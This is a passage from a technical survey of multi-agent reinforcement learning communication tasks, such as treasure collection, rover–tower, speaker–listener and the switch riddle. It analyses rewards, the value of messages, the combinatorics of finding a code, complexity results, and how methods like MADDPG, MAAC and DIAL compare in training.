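| Need for messages | None, and no channel | The rover has no other way to learn where to go |
| Roles | Hunters collect and deliver, banks receive | Towers see and send, rovers move |
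| Rewards | Shared gains, plus penalties for collisions | One reward for each pair |
| Change of partner | A hunter's relevant bank changes with its load | A new random partner each episode |

The roles in rover–tower are more lopsided than in treasure collection. A hunter can still earn the reward for collecting if it ignores the banks, but a rover that ignores its tower has no information to act on, and the tower then can't affect its own reward. This dependence makes the pairing useful for studying communication, and it probably also explains why agents trained separately did surprisingly well on treasure collection but failed on rover–tower.

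Iqbal and Sha say they designed rover–tower partly to test whether a method can focus on the right information when its relevance changes during an episode, but the task they describe doesn't quite do this. The pairing changes only between episodes, so the same tower matters to a rover throughout an episode. In treasure collection, the relevant information does change within an episode. An empty-handed hunter needs to know where the treasure and the other hunters are, and once it has picked up a treasure, it needs to know where the matching bank is.

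### Later versions of treasure collection

Other researchers have tested learning algorithms on both tasks, sometimes with the tasks unchanged. *F2A2* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2020) repeats the original description of both almost word for word. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in MARL via Trust-Region Decomposition* (2021) includes rover–tower, with the same eight agents and five symbols, in a set of four coordination tasks.

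Treasure collection has changed more, mainly in its rewards. In *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2020), banks earn the rewards for collecting and depositing, while hunters only lose reward for collisions, a change meant to make the task harder. A hunter trained only on its own reward would do best to avoid the others and collect nothing, so this version makes sense only for methods that train each agent to raise the whole team's reward. *Efficient Policy Generation in Multi-Agent Systems via Hypergraph Neural Network* (2022) attributes the task to Iqbal and Sha but describes each hunter as earning its own reward for the treasure it collects. That would remove much of the credit assignment problem that Iqbal and Sha wanted the task to pose.

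Other papers changed how agents are paired with banks. *Distributional Reward Estimation for Effective Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses as many banks as collectors, and each collector has to find its own bank, so it has a single relevant partner, a little like a rover with its tower. *Parallel Knowledge Transfer in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) moves the task to a grid maze with half as many banks as agents. Each agent may take only one treasure from each site, and the team loses a lot of reward when an agent brings treasure to the wrong bank. Its second version keeps the particle world but makes the treasures and banks move at random, so the banks no longer learn.

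The Farama Foundation added a maintained version to its MPE2 package in April 2026. According to Farama Foundation's *Release Notes* (2026), Iqbal and Sha's scenario file inspired it. Farama Foundation's *Collect Treasure* has the same default numbers as the original: six collectors, two banks (which it calls deposits) and six treasures. A collector can hold one treasure at a time. The documentation gives exact rewards:

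- +5 when a collector with empty hands touches a treasure;
- +5 when a collector touches the matching bank with the right treasure;
- −5 for each pair of collectors that overlap;
- −0.1 times a distance, which draws collectors towards the nearest treasure or the right bank, and draws banks towards collectors that carry their colour.

A delivery therefore earns 10 points, and a single overlap cancels half of that. The distance reward gives untrained agents some guidance before they first touch a treasure by chance. Iqbal and Sha don't mention such a reward in their paper. The documentation also calls both +5 rewards global and doesn't exclude the banks from the reward for collecting, which Iqbal and Sha give only to hunters.

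According to the documentation, a collector observes 86 numbers: 6 for its own position, velocity and load, 8 for each of the seven other agents, including what they carry, and 4 for each of the six treasures. A bank observes 84 because it carries nothing. It isn't shown its own colour, but it can infer it from the other bank's, since there are only two. Each agent can therefore work out the complete state of the world, except where the next treasure will appear. Agents could use messages to share their plans, but a partner would already have access to any facts they sent about the current state.

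The task is hard for critics that take in every agent's observations because the input is so large. The eight agents together observe 684 numbers. With ten collectors instead of six, the team would grow by half, but the total would more than double, to 1,412. Iqbal and Sha suspected that the large observations were why the algorithm of Lowe and colleagues did poorly on treasure collection.

By default, episodes in the MPE2 version last 25 steps, compared with the 100 that Iqbal and Sha recommend for the original. If collectors accelerate like the agents in cooperative navigation, a collector needs roughly 15 steps to fetch a treasure one unit away and carry it one unit to a bank. It therefore has time for one delivery and part of another in 25 steps, and about six in 100, so scores under the default depend mostly on the first trip. In September 2026, the Farama Foundation corrected the rewards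 for collecting and depositing in MPE2 1.1.1. Scores from earlier releases may not be comparable with later ones, even though the task is still called `collect_treasure_v1`.

### Relatives of rover–tower

Farama Foundation's *MPE2 Documentation* (2026) lists twelve tasks, not including rover–tower. Researchers who want the original have to either run Iqbal and Sha's code, written for Python 3.6 and PyTorch 0.3 with a modified copy of the particle environments, or rebuild the task from the description. The description doesn't specify what the rover and the tower observe, so two reconstructions could differ in whether a rover observes its own velocity or which tower is guiding it.

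Some later tasks vary the same division between an agent that sees and an agent that moves. *Learning to Communicate Using Counterfactual Reasoning* (2020) extends the speaker–listener task in two ways. In one variant, a single speaker guides three listeners, each with its own landmark to reach. In the other, the speaker and the listener can't communicate directly, so a third agent has to learn to pass messages between them. This adds a second place where a code can fail, because the third agent must both understand the speaker and be understood by the listener. Unlike rover–tower, neither variant shuffles partners between episodes.

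*Over-communicate no more* (2022) uses a grid maze task that is closer to a single rover–tower pair. The speaker sees the whole grid, including the listener and the goal, but can't act in it. At each step it sends either a null message or one of four symbols. In one condition the listener, like a rover, observes only the message. In another it also sees the three squares directly in front of it. Comparing the two conditions shows how much the listener relies on the speaker when it can find part of the way itself.

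The listener is easier to guide in the maze than in rover–tower. In one of the mazes, the listener always starts from the same square and the goal is always in one of four corners. A listener with memory that had learned the four routes could receive one symbol for the corner and walk there without further help. A rover starts from a different place each time, so it cannot rely on memorized routes. But the maze gives both agents a reward of 1 only if the listener reaches the goal within 100 steps, so agents that have not yet found a code get no reward for moving in roughly the right direction, whereas a rover and its tower get one at every step.

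## When a message has value and how much it must carry

Before training any agents, researchers can use a task's rules to work out how much a message channel could add to the score, how many symbols an agent would have to send, and how many of the possible codes would work. The most useful result is the highest return a team could reach without messages, because researchers can compare a trained team's score with it.

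### The value of a channel

Let $V_{\text{ch}}$ be the highest expected return that any joint policy can reach with the channel, and $V_0$ the highest without it. The value of communication is $V_{\text{ch}} - V_0$. This value is a property of the task, because both terms refer to the best possible team. It can't be negative if staying silent carries no penalty, since a team can always ignore its channel. A trained team may still fail to find a good code and score below a team that never had a channel.

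Messages have no value when every agent already observes everything it needs to choose its own best action. In cooperative navigation, for example, each agent can work out its own part of the best plan. Pynadath and Tambe point out that messages also have no value when no agent observes anything, because the agents have nothing to tell each other.

*When to Communicate* (2026) traces the value of communication to differences between the agents' beliefs about the hidden state. Such differences are necessary, but they must also concern something the receiver can act on. A tower could tell its rover where another rover is going, which the rover doesn't know, and the rover's best move would stay the same. Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, therefore score a message $m$ by how much it improves the receiver's best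 option:

$$\Delta Q_j(m) = \max_a Q_j(o_j, m, a) - \max_a Q_j(o_j, \varnothing, a).$$

Here $Q_j(o_j, m, a)$ is agent $j$'s expected return if it observes $o_j$, receives $m$ and takes action $a$, and $\varnothing$ is a null message. A message about another rover's destination scores zero, however many bits it contains.

A single message can have a negative score even when it is useful. For example, a listener standing on the red landmark with one step left may learn that the target is blue. This lowers the return it can expect, so the score is negative, even though the listener now knows which way to move. Information never lowers the best expected return when averaged over all the messages a truthful speaker might send. Amoh and colleagues average over many samples when they use the score in training.

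### Three landmarks

The speaker–listener task is simple enough to solve by hand. Put the landmarks at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), make each equally likely to be the target, and let the loss at each step be the listener's squared distance from the target. If the listener has no information about the target, its expected loss at position $x$ is

$$\frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\lVert x - g_k\rVert^2 = \lVert x - \bar g\rVert^2 + \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=1}^{3}\lVert g_k - \bar g\rVert^2,$$

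where $g_k$ are the landmarks and $\bar g$ is their centre, (1/3, 1/3). Only the first term depends on $x$, and it is zero at the centre. The squared distances from there to the landmarks are 2/9, 5/9 and 5/9, so the expected loss is 4/9. Waiting on the landmark at (0, 0) would cost 2/3, and waiting on either of the others would cost 1. The centre is also where Lowe and colleagues saw listeners settle when training produced no working code.

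A message that identifies the target cuts the loss to zero once the listener has arrived. Communication is therefore worth 4/9 per step, not counting the listener's travel time.

The same figure holds on average in the real task, where the landmarks' positions are random. A coordinate drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 has a variance of 1/3. The mean squared deviation of three draws from their own mean is on average two thirds of that, or 2/9, which gives 4/9 over the two axes. A listener without information loses at least this much per step on average, wherever it goes. Over 25 steps, a pair that doesn't communicate can therefore average at most −11.1 under the Farama rewards, or −22.2 under OpenAI's doubled ones.

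A pair with a code can do much better. If the listener starts at (0, 0), waits one step for the symbol and then pushes towards a landmark one unit away, its return is about −4.1 under the Farama rewards. If the target is the landmark it started on, its return is 0. The average over the three targets is −2.7. A trained pair whose average over many episodes is clearly above −11.1 must be using its channel, provided the task is unchanged. A lower average is weaker evidence that the channel is unused, because a listener that moves badly may score poorly even with a good code.

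Amoh and colleagues give a general lower bound on the value of communication, for tasks too complicated to solve this way:

$$\frac{\Delta_{\min}}{1-\gamma}\sum_i \frac{(I_i - \log 2)_+}{\log |A_i|}.$$

$\Delta_{\min}$ is the gap in reward between the best action and the others, $|A_i|$ is the number of actions agent $i$ has, and $I_i$ is the information about its best action that is in the state but not in its own observation. The subscript + means negative values count as zero. The bound can hold only for a team that makes the best use of its messages, since a team that ignores them gains nothing.

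The bound is loose in a one-step version of the task, where the listener chooses one of three landmarks and earns 1 if it is right. Without a message it succeeds a third of the time, so the true value of communication is 2/3, while the bound gives 0.37. With two landmarks the true value is 1/2 and the bound gives 0. A bound of zero therefore does not show that messages have no value, though a positive bound does show that they have some.

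### Counting bits

The speaker has to convey $\log_2 3 \approx 1.58$ bits only once to identify one of three equally likely targets. Its channel can carry that much at every step, or about 40 bits over 25 steps, although the last symbol arrives too late to use.

A listener with memory needs to receive a symbol only once, while one without memory needs the speaker to keep repeating it. The memoryless listener could in principle use its velocity to tell where it was heading, but it would have to learn to do so. Memory would also let a pair use a smaller vocabulary. With only two symbols, the speaker could send two in a row, which gives enough combinations (four) to distinguish three targets.

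If the listener has no memory and the speaker sends the same symbol throughout, vocabulary size limits the score. The table gives the lowest possible expected loss for the landmarks above, once the listener is in position.

| Symbols available | Best code | Expected loss per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The symbol carries no information, and the listener waits at the centre | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |
| 2 | One symbol for (0, 1), the other for both (0, 0) and (1, 0) | 1/6 ≈ 0.17 |
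| 3 | One symbol for each landmark | 0 |
| 4 or more | As with three | 0 |

With two symbols, the listener waits halfway between the two landmarks that share one, so the loss depends on how far apart they are. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) share a symbol, the loss is 1/3, twice as high as when a closer pair does. Both codes carry 0.92 bits about the target, so they would score the same on a measure of how informative the messages are, though the code that pairs closer landmarks is worth 0.28 per step and the other only 0.11.

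*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (Bedaywi, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) defines the necessary bandwidth as the fewest bits with which any code, however hard to find, reaches a given expected reward. In its model, two agents observe different facts and exchange bits, and then someone chooses an action that determines a reward for everyone. For the three landmarks, an expected reward of −4/9 requires 0 bits, −1/6 requires 1 bit, and 0 requires 2 bits, because 1.58 bits rounds up to 2 when the speaker sends whole bits.

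### Steering by remote control

In rover–tower, the tower's five symbols carry up to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits per step, enough to specify one of the rover's five moves. The tower can therefore tell the rover which move to make at each step, as in the example episode, without ever identifying the destination.

Goldman and Zilberstein call such messages instructions, meaning constraints on what the receiver will do. They prove that if the agents' observations together determine the state, and every message costs the same, no language does better than one in which agents report what they observe. The tower can't report what it observes in one symbol, but instructions work almost as well in this task because the rover has little or no information that the tower lacks. The tower can therefore choose the rover's best move itself, and the pair loses only the one step of delay.

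Sending the destination's position would take longer. The displacement from rover to destination can be anything from −2 to 2 on each axis. To specify it to within a square of side 0.1, the tower would have to distinguish 40 × 40 = 1,600 squares, which takes 10.6 bits, or five symbols in a row. The rover would have to remember all five and then steer without seeing where it was going. Iqbal and Sha's rovers have no memory, so they couldn't use such a code.

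The rover would depend completely on the tower's messages. A researcher looking for symbols that stand for places might still conclude that the messages mean very little, because the same destination calls for "right" at one moment and "up" at the next.

The best possible return for a silent rover depends on whether it observes its own position, which Iqbal and Sha don't specify. Suppose that starting points and destinations are spread evenly between −1 and 1 on each axis, as in the other particle tasks. A rover that doesn't observe its position can do no better than stay where it is, because its destination is equally likely to lie in opposite directions. It will be 1.04 units away on average, for a return of about −26 over 25 steps. A rover that does observe its position could drive to the centre of the square, from which a random destination is 0.77 units away on average, so its best return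 is at most about −19. A score of −22 would therefore prove that the rover uses its tower's messages if it doesn't observe its position, but not if it does.

### Finding the code

Even a channel with enough capacity does not help until the agents agree on a code. Suppose that in the speaker–listener task the speaker sends one of three symbols and the listener then goes to one of the three landmarks. The speaker's code assigns a symbol to each target, which it can do in $3^3 = 27$ ways. The listener's code assigns a landmark to each symbol, also in 27 ways, so there are 27 × 27 = 729 pairs of codes. The listener always reaches the target only if the speaker uses a different symbol for each target, which it can do in 3! = 6 ways, and the listener's code maps each symbol back to its target. Only 6 of the 729 pairs meet both conditions, or about 1 in 122.

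| Targets the listener finds, out of three | Pairs of codes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 156 | 21% |
| 1 | 423 | 58% |
| 2 | 144 | 20% |
| 3 | 6 | 1% |

A computer could try all 729 pairs in an instant, but learning agents can't search this way because each controls only its own half of the pair and adjusts it in response to reward.

Foerster and colleagues described an obstacle to learning to communicate, which is that untrained agents have nothing to learn from each other. Cope and McBurney (2024) formalise it in *Mimicry and the Emergence of Cooperative Communication*. A listener that receives $m$ and takes action $a$ can expect a reward of $\sum_z P(z \mid m)\,U(a \mid z)$, where $z$ is the hidden fact and $U$ the reward. If the speaker sends symbols at random, $P(z \mid m) = P(z)$, so each action has the same expected reward whichever symbol the listener receives. Rewarding the listener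 by its distance from the target, as the real task does, gives it a reason to move, but only towards the centre, whatever the symbol. Once it goes there every time, the speaker's choice of symbol has no effect on the reward.

Partial success creates a further obstacle. Suppose the speaker sends symbol 1 for both red and green and symbol 2 for blue. The listener goes to red on symbol 1 and to blue on symbols 2 and 3. They succeed in two episodes out of three, whenever the target isn't green. If the listener starts going to green on symbol 1, it gains the green episodes and loses the red ones. A perfect code would need symbol 3 for green, but if the speaker tries this, the listener goes to blue, and the failure makes the speaker less likely to try it again. The listener would first have to change its response to symbol 3, but the speaker never sends that symbol under the current code, so the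 listener has no reason to change. Both agents get the same reward, which doesn't show whose half of the code is at fault.

In 87 of the 729 pairs, neither agent can raise the success rate by changing its own code alone. Six of these are the perfect pairs. In another 72 the listener finds two targets, as in the example, and in the remaining 9 the speaker always sends the same symbol and the listener always goes to the same landmark. Agents can still leave the 81 imperfect pairs, because random exploration may change the response to an unused symbol and make improvement possible. But the reward doesn't favor that change, and a pair with a 67% success rate can look as if it only needs more training.

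With two targets, the problem is much milder. Two of the 16 pairs of codes are perfect, as *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025) illustrates. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (2011) reports a proof by Argiento and colleagues that two simple learners eventually reach a perfect code in this case if each chooses an option with probability proportional to the rewards it has brought so far. With five meanings and five symbols, as in remote control, 120 of the 9,765,625 pairs are perfect, or about 1 in 81,000. Rewards at every step make the rover's problem easier, since a rover that reads only "left" and "right" correctly already gets closer to its destination.

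Cope and McBurney also analyse speakers that have other work to do. In their model, a speaker that stays silent earns the team a fixed reward $u$, and a correct guess by the listener earns 1. With three possible facts, a silent team can expect $u + 1/3$. They prove that a communicating team beats the best silent team only if the listener guesses correctly more often than $u + 1/3$ when it receives a signal. If $u$ is 0.5, the threshold is 0.83. A perfect code then beats silence, but a code that works for two of the three facts earns less than silence, so agents can't improve their code gradually from silence. In the speaker–listener and rover–tower tasks, the senders have no other work, which corresponds to $u = 0$, so any improvement over guessing makes communication worthwhile.

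Bedaywi and colleagues show that finding a good code becomes much harder as the number of possible observations grows. A one-bit code divides the speaker's $n$ possible observations into two groups, which can be done in $2^n$ ways. Three colours allow only 8 codes, but a tower that sees its rover and destination on a 10 × 10 grid has 10,000 possible observations, and so $2^{10{,}000}$ one-bit codes. Their efficient method finds a code that earns close to any achievable reward, but the code may be exponentially longer than necessary. Unless P = NP, no efficient method for finding perfect codes can always avoid such an increase. If the shortest perfect code takes 10 bits, an efficient method may need 256 bits.

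They also warn that agreement between agents does not mean their code is good. In some of the games they construct, two agents who tell each other which action they prefer agree immediately but earn almost nothing.

### How hard it is to design the best team

The same difficulty appears in the theory of computation. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, first presented in 2000, proved that deciding whether a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with at least a given expected reward is NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. NEXP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, and a complete problem is among the hardest in its class. No method can solve every instance of this problem in polynomial time, and the proof does not assume that P differs from NP.

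Their proof turns a puzzle about tiling a large square grid into a task for two agents. The environment picks two positions in the grid and shows one to each agent. Each agent then names a tile type without knowing its partner's position. If the positions are the same, the tiles must be the same, and if the positions are adjacent, the tiles must fit together. The agents can be sure to avoid a penalty only if they have agreed beforehand on a complete, consistent tiling of the grid, and finding one is NEXP-complete.

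Messages would make this task easy, because agents that told each other their positions would need only two tiles that fit there, which they could look up in a list. But if a consistent tiling exists, a silent team that knows it never incurs a penalty, so the channel has no value by the definition above. A channel can therefore make a good team much easier to find even when it can't improve the best possible return, and this may help learning agents a great deal in training.

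Pynadath and Tambe worked out how the difficulty of the problem depends on what the agents observe and what messages cost. Each entry in the table is a complexity class for which the problem is complete.

| What the agents observe | No messages | Messages that may cost something | Free messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent observes the full state | P | P | P |
| Their observations together determine the state | NEXP | NEXP | P |
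| Even together, their observations leave something out | NEXP | NEXP | PSPACE |
| Nothing | NP | NP | NP |

P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, NP those whose solutions it can check in polynomial time, and PSPACE those it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. In the last column, messages are also instant, noiseless and long enough to hold a full observation, so the team acts as one decision-maker that has every agent's observations. If the combined observations still don't reveal the full state, the team faces an ordinary partially observable problem, so the entry is PSPACE rather than P.

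Adding costly messages to a Dec-POMDP doesn't change the worst-case complexity of planning. The problem gets no easier, because messages may cost so much that the best team never sends any. It gets no harder, because a Dec-POMDP with costly messages reduces to an ordinary one, as *A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (2026) notes. Goldman and Zilberstein found that the problem with costly messages is only NP-complete if the agents' observations together determine the state and each agent's moves and observations are independent of the other's.

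Liu, You and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Learning-to-Communicate with Quasi-Classical Information Structures*, looked for conditions under which a computer can find good policies for acting and communicating in reasonable time. One condition is that an agent decides what to share using only information that all the agents already have. Without it, the problem is NP-hard even when most of the other conditions hold. When all the conditions hold, they prove running times only slightly worse than polynomial for several examples. Their agents choose which of their observations to pass on, so the messages have meaning from the start. The guarantees don't cover a speaker that has to invent a code, because it chooses its symbol according to a colour that only it can see.

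These results describe how the worst cases grow as problems get larger, so they don't determine how hard a particular small task is. The speaker–listener task has three targets and a fixed size. It is nearly a one-agent problem, since three symbols let the speaker send everything it observes, and a person can write a nearly optimal policy in a few lines. The results also concern a designer who knows the rules and computes both policies in advance, so they don't predict whether two agents that learn from rewards will find one of the six perfect codes or stop at one of the 81 imperfect pairs, which are just as stable against a change by one agent.

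A task in an easier complexity class isn't necessarily better or more practical. Pynadath and Tambe note that even problems in P can be impractical, because the effort of solving them grows with the number of states, which may be enormous. They add that switching off all the agents' sensors would reduce the difficulty from NEXP to NP, but would probably reduce the reward the team could earn.

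## Training comparisons: which methods learn to use the channel

The most common experiment in this field is to train several learning methods on one task and compare their returns. A high return is evidence of a learned code only when the receiver has no other source for a fact it needs, as in speaker–listener and rover–tower. The methods differ mainly in how a sender learns which symbol to send and in what the critic takes as input.

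### How a network learns to send a symbol

Neural networks learn through small adjustments, but a discrete symbol can't change by a small amount because there is nothing between symbol 2 and symbol 3.

One method treats the symbol as an action like any other and learns by trial and error. Foerster and colleagues call their version reinforced inter-agent learning, or RIAL. Each agent's network estimates a value for every move and every symbol. The agent usually takes the move and the symbol with the highest estimates, but 5% of the time it picks at random. Training then corrects the estimate for the symbol the agent sent, and does not show how the receiver would have responded to other symbols.

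In the Gumbel-Softmax approximation, the network gives each symbol $k$ a score $\ell_k$, adds a random number $g_k$ drawn from a Gumbel distribution, and outputs

$$y_k = \frac{\exp((\ell_k + g_k)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\ell_j + g_j)/\tau)}.$$

Lowering the temperature $\tau$ brings the output closer to a single symbol. If the three sums $\ell_k + g_k$ are 1.5, 1.8 and 0.3, a temperature of 1 gives (0.38, 0.51, 0.11) and a temperature of 0.1 gives (0.05, 0.95, 0.00). Because $y$ changes smoothly with the scores, training can calculate which small change in the scores would raise the critic's estimate. The calculation is biased because it finds the best adjustment for a blend of symbols, while the receiver eventually gets only one. In a variant called the straight-through estimator, the sender transmits a single symbol during training and uses the smooth version only to calculate the adjustment,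 but this is also biased.

Foerster and colleagues' other method, differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), lets agents send real numbers during training and bits afterwards. During training the message is thus part of the network, and the receiver's error can flow back through it to the sender. After training, a positive number becomes a 1 and any other number a 0, which would garble any code that relied on fine differences between numbers. To prevent this, DIAL adds random noise to each message in training and squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. With enough noise, the receiver can reliably tell only two values apart, so the sender learns to send something close to a bit.

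Foerster and colleagues explain DIAL's advantage over RIAL with a small game. Agent 1 sees a random bit $s_1$ and sends one bit. Agent 2 sees another random bit $s_2$ and chooses an action $a_2$, and the reward is $(-1)^{s_1+s_2+a_2}$. Agent 2 can't tell which action wins without knowing $s_1$. Until the agents have a code, the average reward is 0 for every message, so trial and error gives agent 1 no reason to prefer one message to another. In DIAL, the correction that flows back to agent 1 also depends on what agent 2 saw and did, so the corrections don't cancel out and agent 1 can start to learn.

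### The switch riddle

Foerster and colleagues compared the two methods on a riddle about prisoners in separate cells. Each day a warden takes a randomly chosen prisoner to a room with a light switch. The prisoner sees the switch, may change it, and may announce that every prisoner has been in the room. The team's reward is 1 for a correct announcement, −1 for a false one, and 0 if the episode ends without one. With $n$ prisoners an episode lasts at most $4n - 6$ days, or six days for three prisoners and ten for four. The switch is a one-bit channel that only the next visitor can read.

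On any day a prisoner is either outside the room, or inside with the switch on, or inside with it off. After $t$ days there are therefore $3^t$ possible histories, and Foerster and colleagues count four choices for each. Over $T$ days, that gives one prisoner

$$4^{3 + 9 + \dots + 3^T} = 4^{(3^{T+1}-3)/2}$$

policies. For ten days this is $4^{88{,}572}$, a number with more than 53,000 digits. Foerster and colleagues give it as the size of the whole four-prisoner problem, but by their own formula it covers a single prisoner. The team has $4^{354{,}288}$ joint policies.

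A team can still do quite well without touching the switch. Three prisoners all visit the room within six days in 540 of 729 equally likely sequences, or 74%. A prisoner who always knew who had visited would earn 0.74 on average, the most that any team can. If whoever is in the room on the last day always announces that everyone has visited, the team earns 0.48, which is 65% of the maximum. If that prisoner also counts his own visits and stays silent when he has made too many for both others to have been there, the team's score rises to 71% of the maximum. A score of 70% would therefore not be evidence that the prisoners use the switch.

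In the first study of the riddle, *Learning to Communicate to Solve Riddles with Deep Distributed Recurrent Q-Networks*, Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016) trained teams of three with either a working switch or a disabled one. Both groups improved at the same rate for about 3,500 episodes, so the agents could have learned everything up to that point without a channel. After that, only the teams with a working switch went on to beat the last-day strategy. They eventually reached the maximum, using the switch to record whether one or two prisoners had visited so far.

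The last-day strategy earns 72% of the maximum with four prisoners. Most of the ten runs approached 90%, but in some the team did no better than the strategy.

DIAL and RIAL both solved the three-prisoner riddle within 5,000 episodes and beat a no-message baseline. With four prisoners, DIAL did best when all the agents shared one network, which takes the agent's number as an input so that agents can still behave differently. RIAL agents with separate networks failed to beat the no-message baseline, even though they could send messages. The gap between the methods was wider in a game where two agents each see a handwritten digit and have to name the other's. Each agent receives four one-bit messages before answering, which can distinguish 16 values, more than enough for the ten digits. DIAL agents learned a binary code for the digits, while RIAL agents learned nothing.

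### MADDPG on the speaker–listener task

DIAL needs a channel through which training can pass corrections. Lowe and colleagues wanted a method that makes no assumption about the channel, and put the extra information into the critic instead. Their method is multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient, or MADDPG. It extends DDPG, a method for one agent that adjusts the policy's output in whatever direction the critic estimates would raise the return. In MADDPG each agent $i$ has its own centralised critic $Q_i$, and the policy $\mu_i$ changes in the direction

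$$\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\;\nabla_{a_i}Q_i(o_1,\dots,o_N,a_1,\dots,a_N)\right],$$

where $\theta_i$ are the policy's weights, $o_i$ is the agent's observation and $a_i = \mu_i(o_i)$. The speaker's symbol is part of $a_i$, in its Gumbel-Softmax form.

The difference matters when the speaker sends the right symbol but the listener drives the wrong way. A DDPG critic for the speaker takes only the target's colour and the symbol as input, so it assigns a low return to a good symbol. MADDPG's critic also takes the listener's position and move, so it can attribute the low return to the listener. Lowe and colleagues use a simplified game to show how quickly such noise grows with team size. If each of $N$ agents starts by choosing between two actions at random, and the team earns a reward only when all of them choose the first, one episode gives a useful correction with probability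 $0.5^N$, which is one in four for two agents and one in 256 for eight.

The comparison covers six methods, each trained on the speaker–listener task for 25,000 episodes with ten random seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers in a run, such as the network's starting weights. All the methods except MADDPG train the speaker and the listener separately.

| Method | Episodes in which the listener reached the target | Average distance from the target |
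|---|---|---|
| MADDPG | 84.0% | 0.133 |
| DDPG | 32.0% | 0.456 |
| DQN, a form of Q-learning | 24.8% | 0.754 |
| TRPO, which limits the size of each policy update | 20.6% | 1.573 |
| Actor-critic | 17.2% | 2.071 |
| REINFORCE | 13.6% | 3.33 |

A listener with no information about the target can reach it in about a third of episodes by always going to the same landmark. MADDPG's 84% is far above that, so its listeners must have used the symbols. The other methods are all at or below a third, and their listeners ignored the speaker and settled in the middle of the landmarks. In the DDPG run that Lowe and colleagues illustrate, the speaker sent the same symbol whatever the target's colour.

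DDPG's average distance of 0.456 suggests that it did not fail completely. Two random landmarks lie 1.04 units apart on average. Wherever a listener stops, its distances to any two landmarks add up to at least the gap between them, so its average distance to the three landmarks is at least half the average gap, or 0.52. A listener that ignored every symbol could not get below 0.52 over many episodes, so some of the ten DDPG runs had probably learned part of a code.

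MADDPG and DDPG differ in what their critics observe, so these results are good evidence that the centralised critic helped, but they do not show that agents trained separately can't learn a code. Lowe and colleagues found that the older methods could succeed when the listener only had to name the speaker's observation, in a single step, or when the agents and landmarks always started from the same evenly spread positions. The difficulty therefore came partly from the long delay between a symbol and its effect, and from the variety of layouts.

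The two methods performed much more similarly on cooperative navigation, which has no channel. With three agents, the average distance was 1.767 for MADDPG and 1.858 for DDPG. With six, it was 3.345 and 3.350. MADDPG's agents collided less, with 0.209 collisions per episode in the three-agent team against 0.375 for DDPG's.

### Attention in treasure collection and rover–tower

Iqbal and Sha call the method built around their attention critic multi-actor-attention-critic, or MAAC. To score agent $i$'s action, the critic turns every agent's observation and action into a vector $e$, and gives agent $j$ the weight

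$$\alpha_j \propto \exp\left(e_j^{\top} W_k^{\top} W_q\, e_i\right),$$

where training sets the matrices $W_k$ and $W_q$. They also tested a version with uniform attention, which fixes every weight at $1/(N-1)$, or one seventh in a team of eight. They gave all the methods about the same number of parameters and ran each with six seeds.

| Method | Treasure collection, no channel | Rover–tower, five symbols |
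|---|---|---|
| MAAC | Good | Good |
| MAAC with uniform attention | Good | Poor |
| MADDPG | Poor | Good with eight agents, worse with more |
| COMA, one critic for the whole team | Poor | Poor |
| DDPG, trained separately | Surprisingly good | Collapses |

The difference between the columns shows how much the ranking of methods depends on the task. In treasure collection, each agent's own observation predicts its reward fairly well, so training the agents separately works and the critic's weighting of the other agents matters little. In rover–tower, uniform attention gives the paired tower's information the same weight as that of each of six other agents, and DDPG's critic for the rover never receives the tower's information.

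In treasure collection, the advantage of learned attention grew with team size. MAAC improved on MADDPG+SAC, the strongest baseline there, by 17% with four agents, 98% with eight and 208% with twelve. MADDPG+SAC is MADDPG rebuilt on the same learning algorithm as MAAC, so this comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the critic. On cooperative navigation, the scores were −1.74 for MAAC, −1.76 with uniform attention, −1.89 for the rebuilt COMA and −2.09 for MADDPG+SAC. Neither task has a communication channel, so none of these differences can come from messages.

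Rover–tower has a message channel, but Iqbal and Sha did not train a no-message baseline on it. DDPG's collapse is a rough substitute, since it shows how badly a team can do when it has a channel but doesn't learn to use it.

The plot of attention weights is even weaker evidence that the rover uses the tower's symbols. It describes the critic, which is absent when the trained rover acts. The plot could look the same for a rover that ignored every symbol, because the critic would still need the tower's observation. For example, the reward of a rover that never moves still depends on its distance from the destination, which the tower observes and the rover does not, so the critic has to use the tower's observation to predict the reward well. The rover's high score is much better evidence that it uses the symbols.

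### Recent scores

Results from 2017 and 2019 are now mainly of historical interest, because later methods and longer training have changed the ranking. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues, 2020) compared nine methods on 25 tasks, and MADDPG came sixth on speaker–listener. *Multi-level Advantage Credit Assignment for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced MACA and tested it on three particle tasks for 8 million steps each. MAPPO, IPPO and HAPPO in the table are versions of proximal policy optimisation, which limits how far each update can change a policy. MAPPO has a centralised critic, and IPPO trains each agent separately.

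| Method | Speaker–listener, Papoudakis and colleagues | Speaker–listener, MACA study | Reference task, MACA study |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACA | – | −9.17 | −12.04 |
| MAPPO | −10.68 | −9.10 | −12.19 |
| HAPPO | – | −9.06 | −12.44 |
| IPPO | −13.10 | −9.41 | −29.63 |
| MADDPG | −13.56 | – | – |
| Independent Q-learning | −18.36 | – | – |
| COMA | −30.40 | −31.80 | −39.71 |

By the silent limit derived earlier, a speaker–listener pair that doesn't communicate can average at most −11.1 over 25 steps if the score counts one agent's reward, or −22.2 if it counts the doubled reward. The four scores near −9 beat both limits, so under the standard rules those pairs used their channel, whichever reward the researchers recorded. MAPPO's −10.68 also beats both, though it is only slightly above −11.1, and COMA's scores beat neither.

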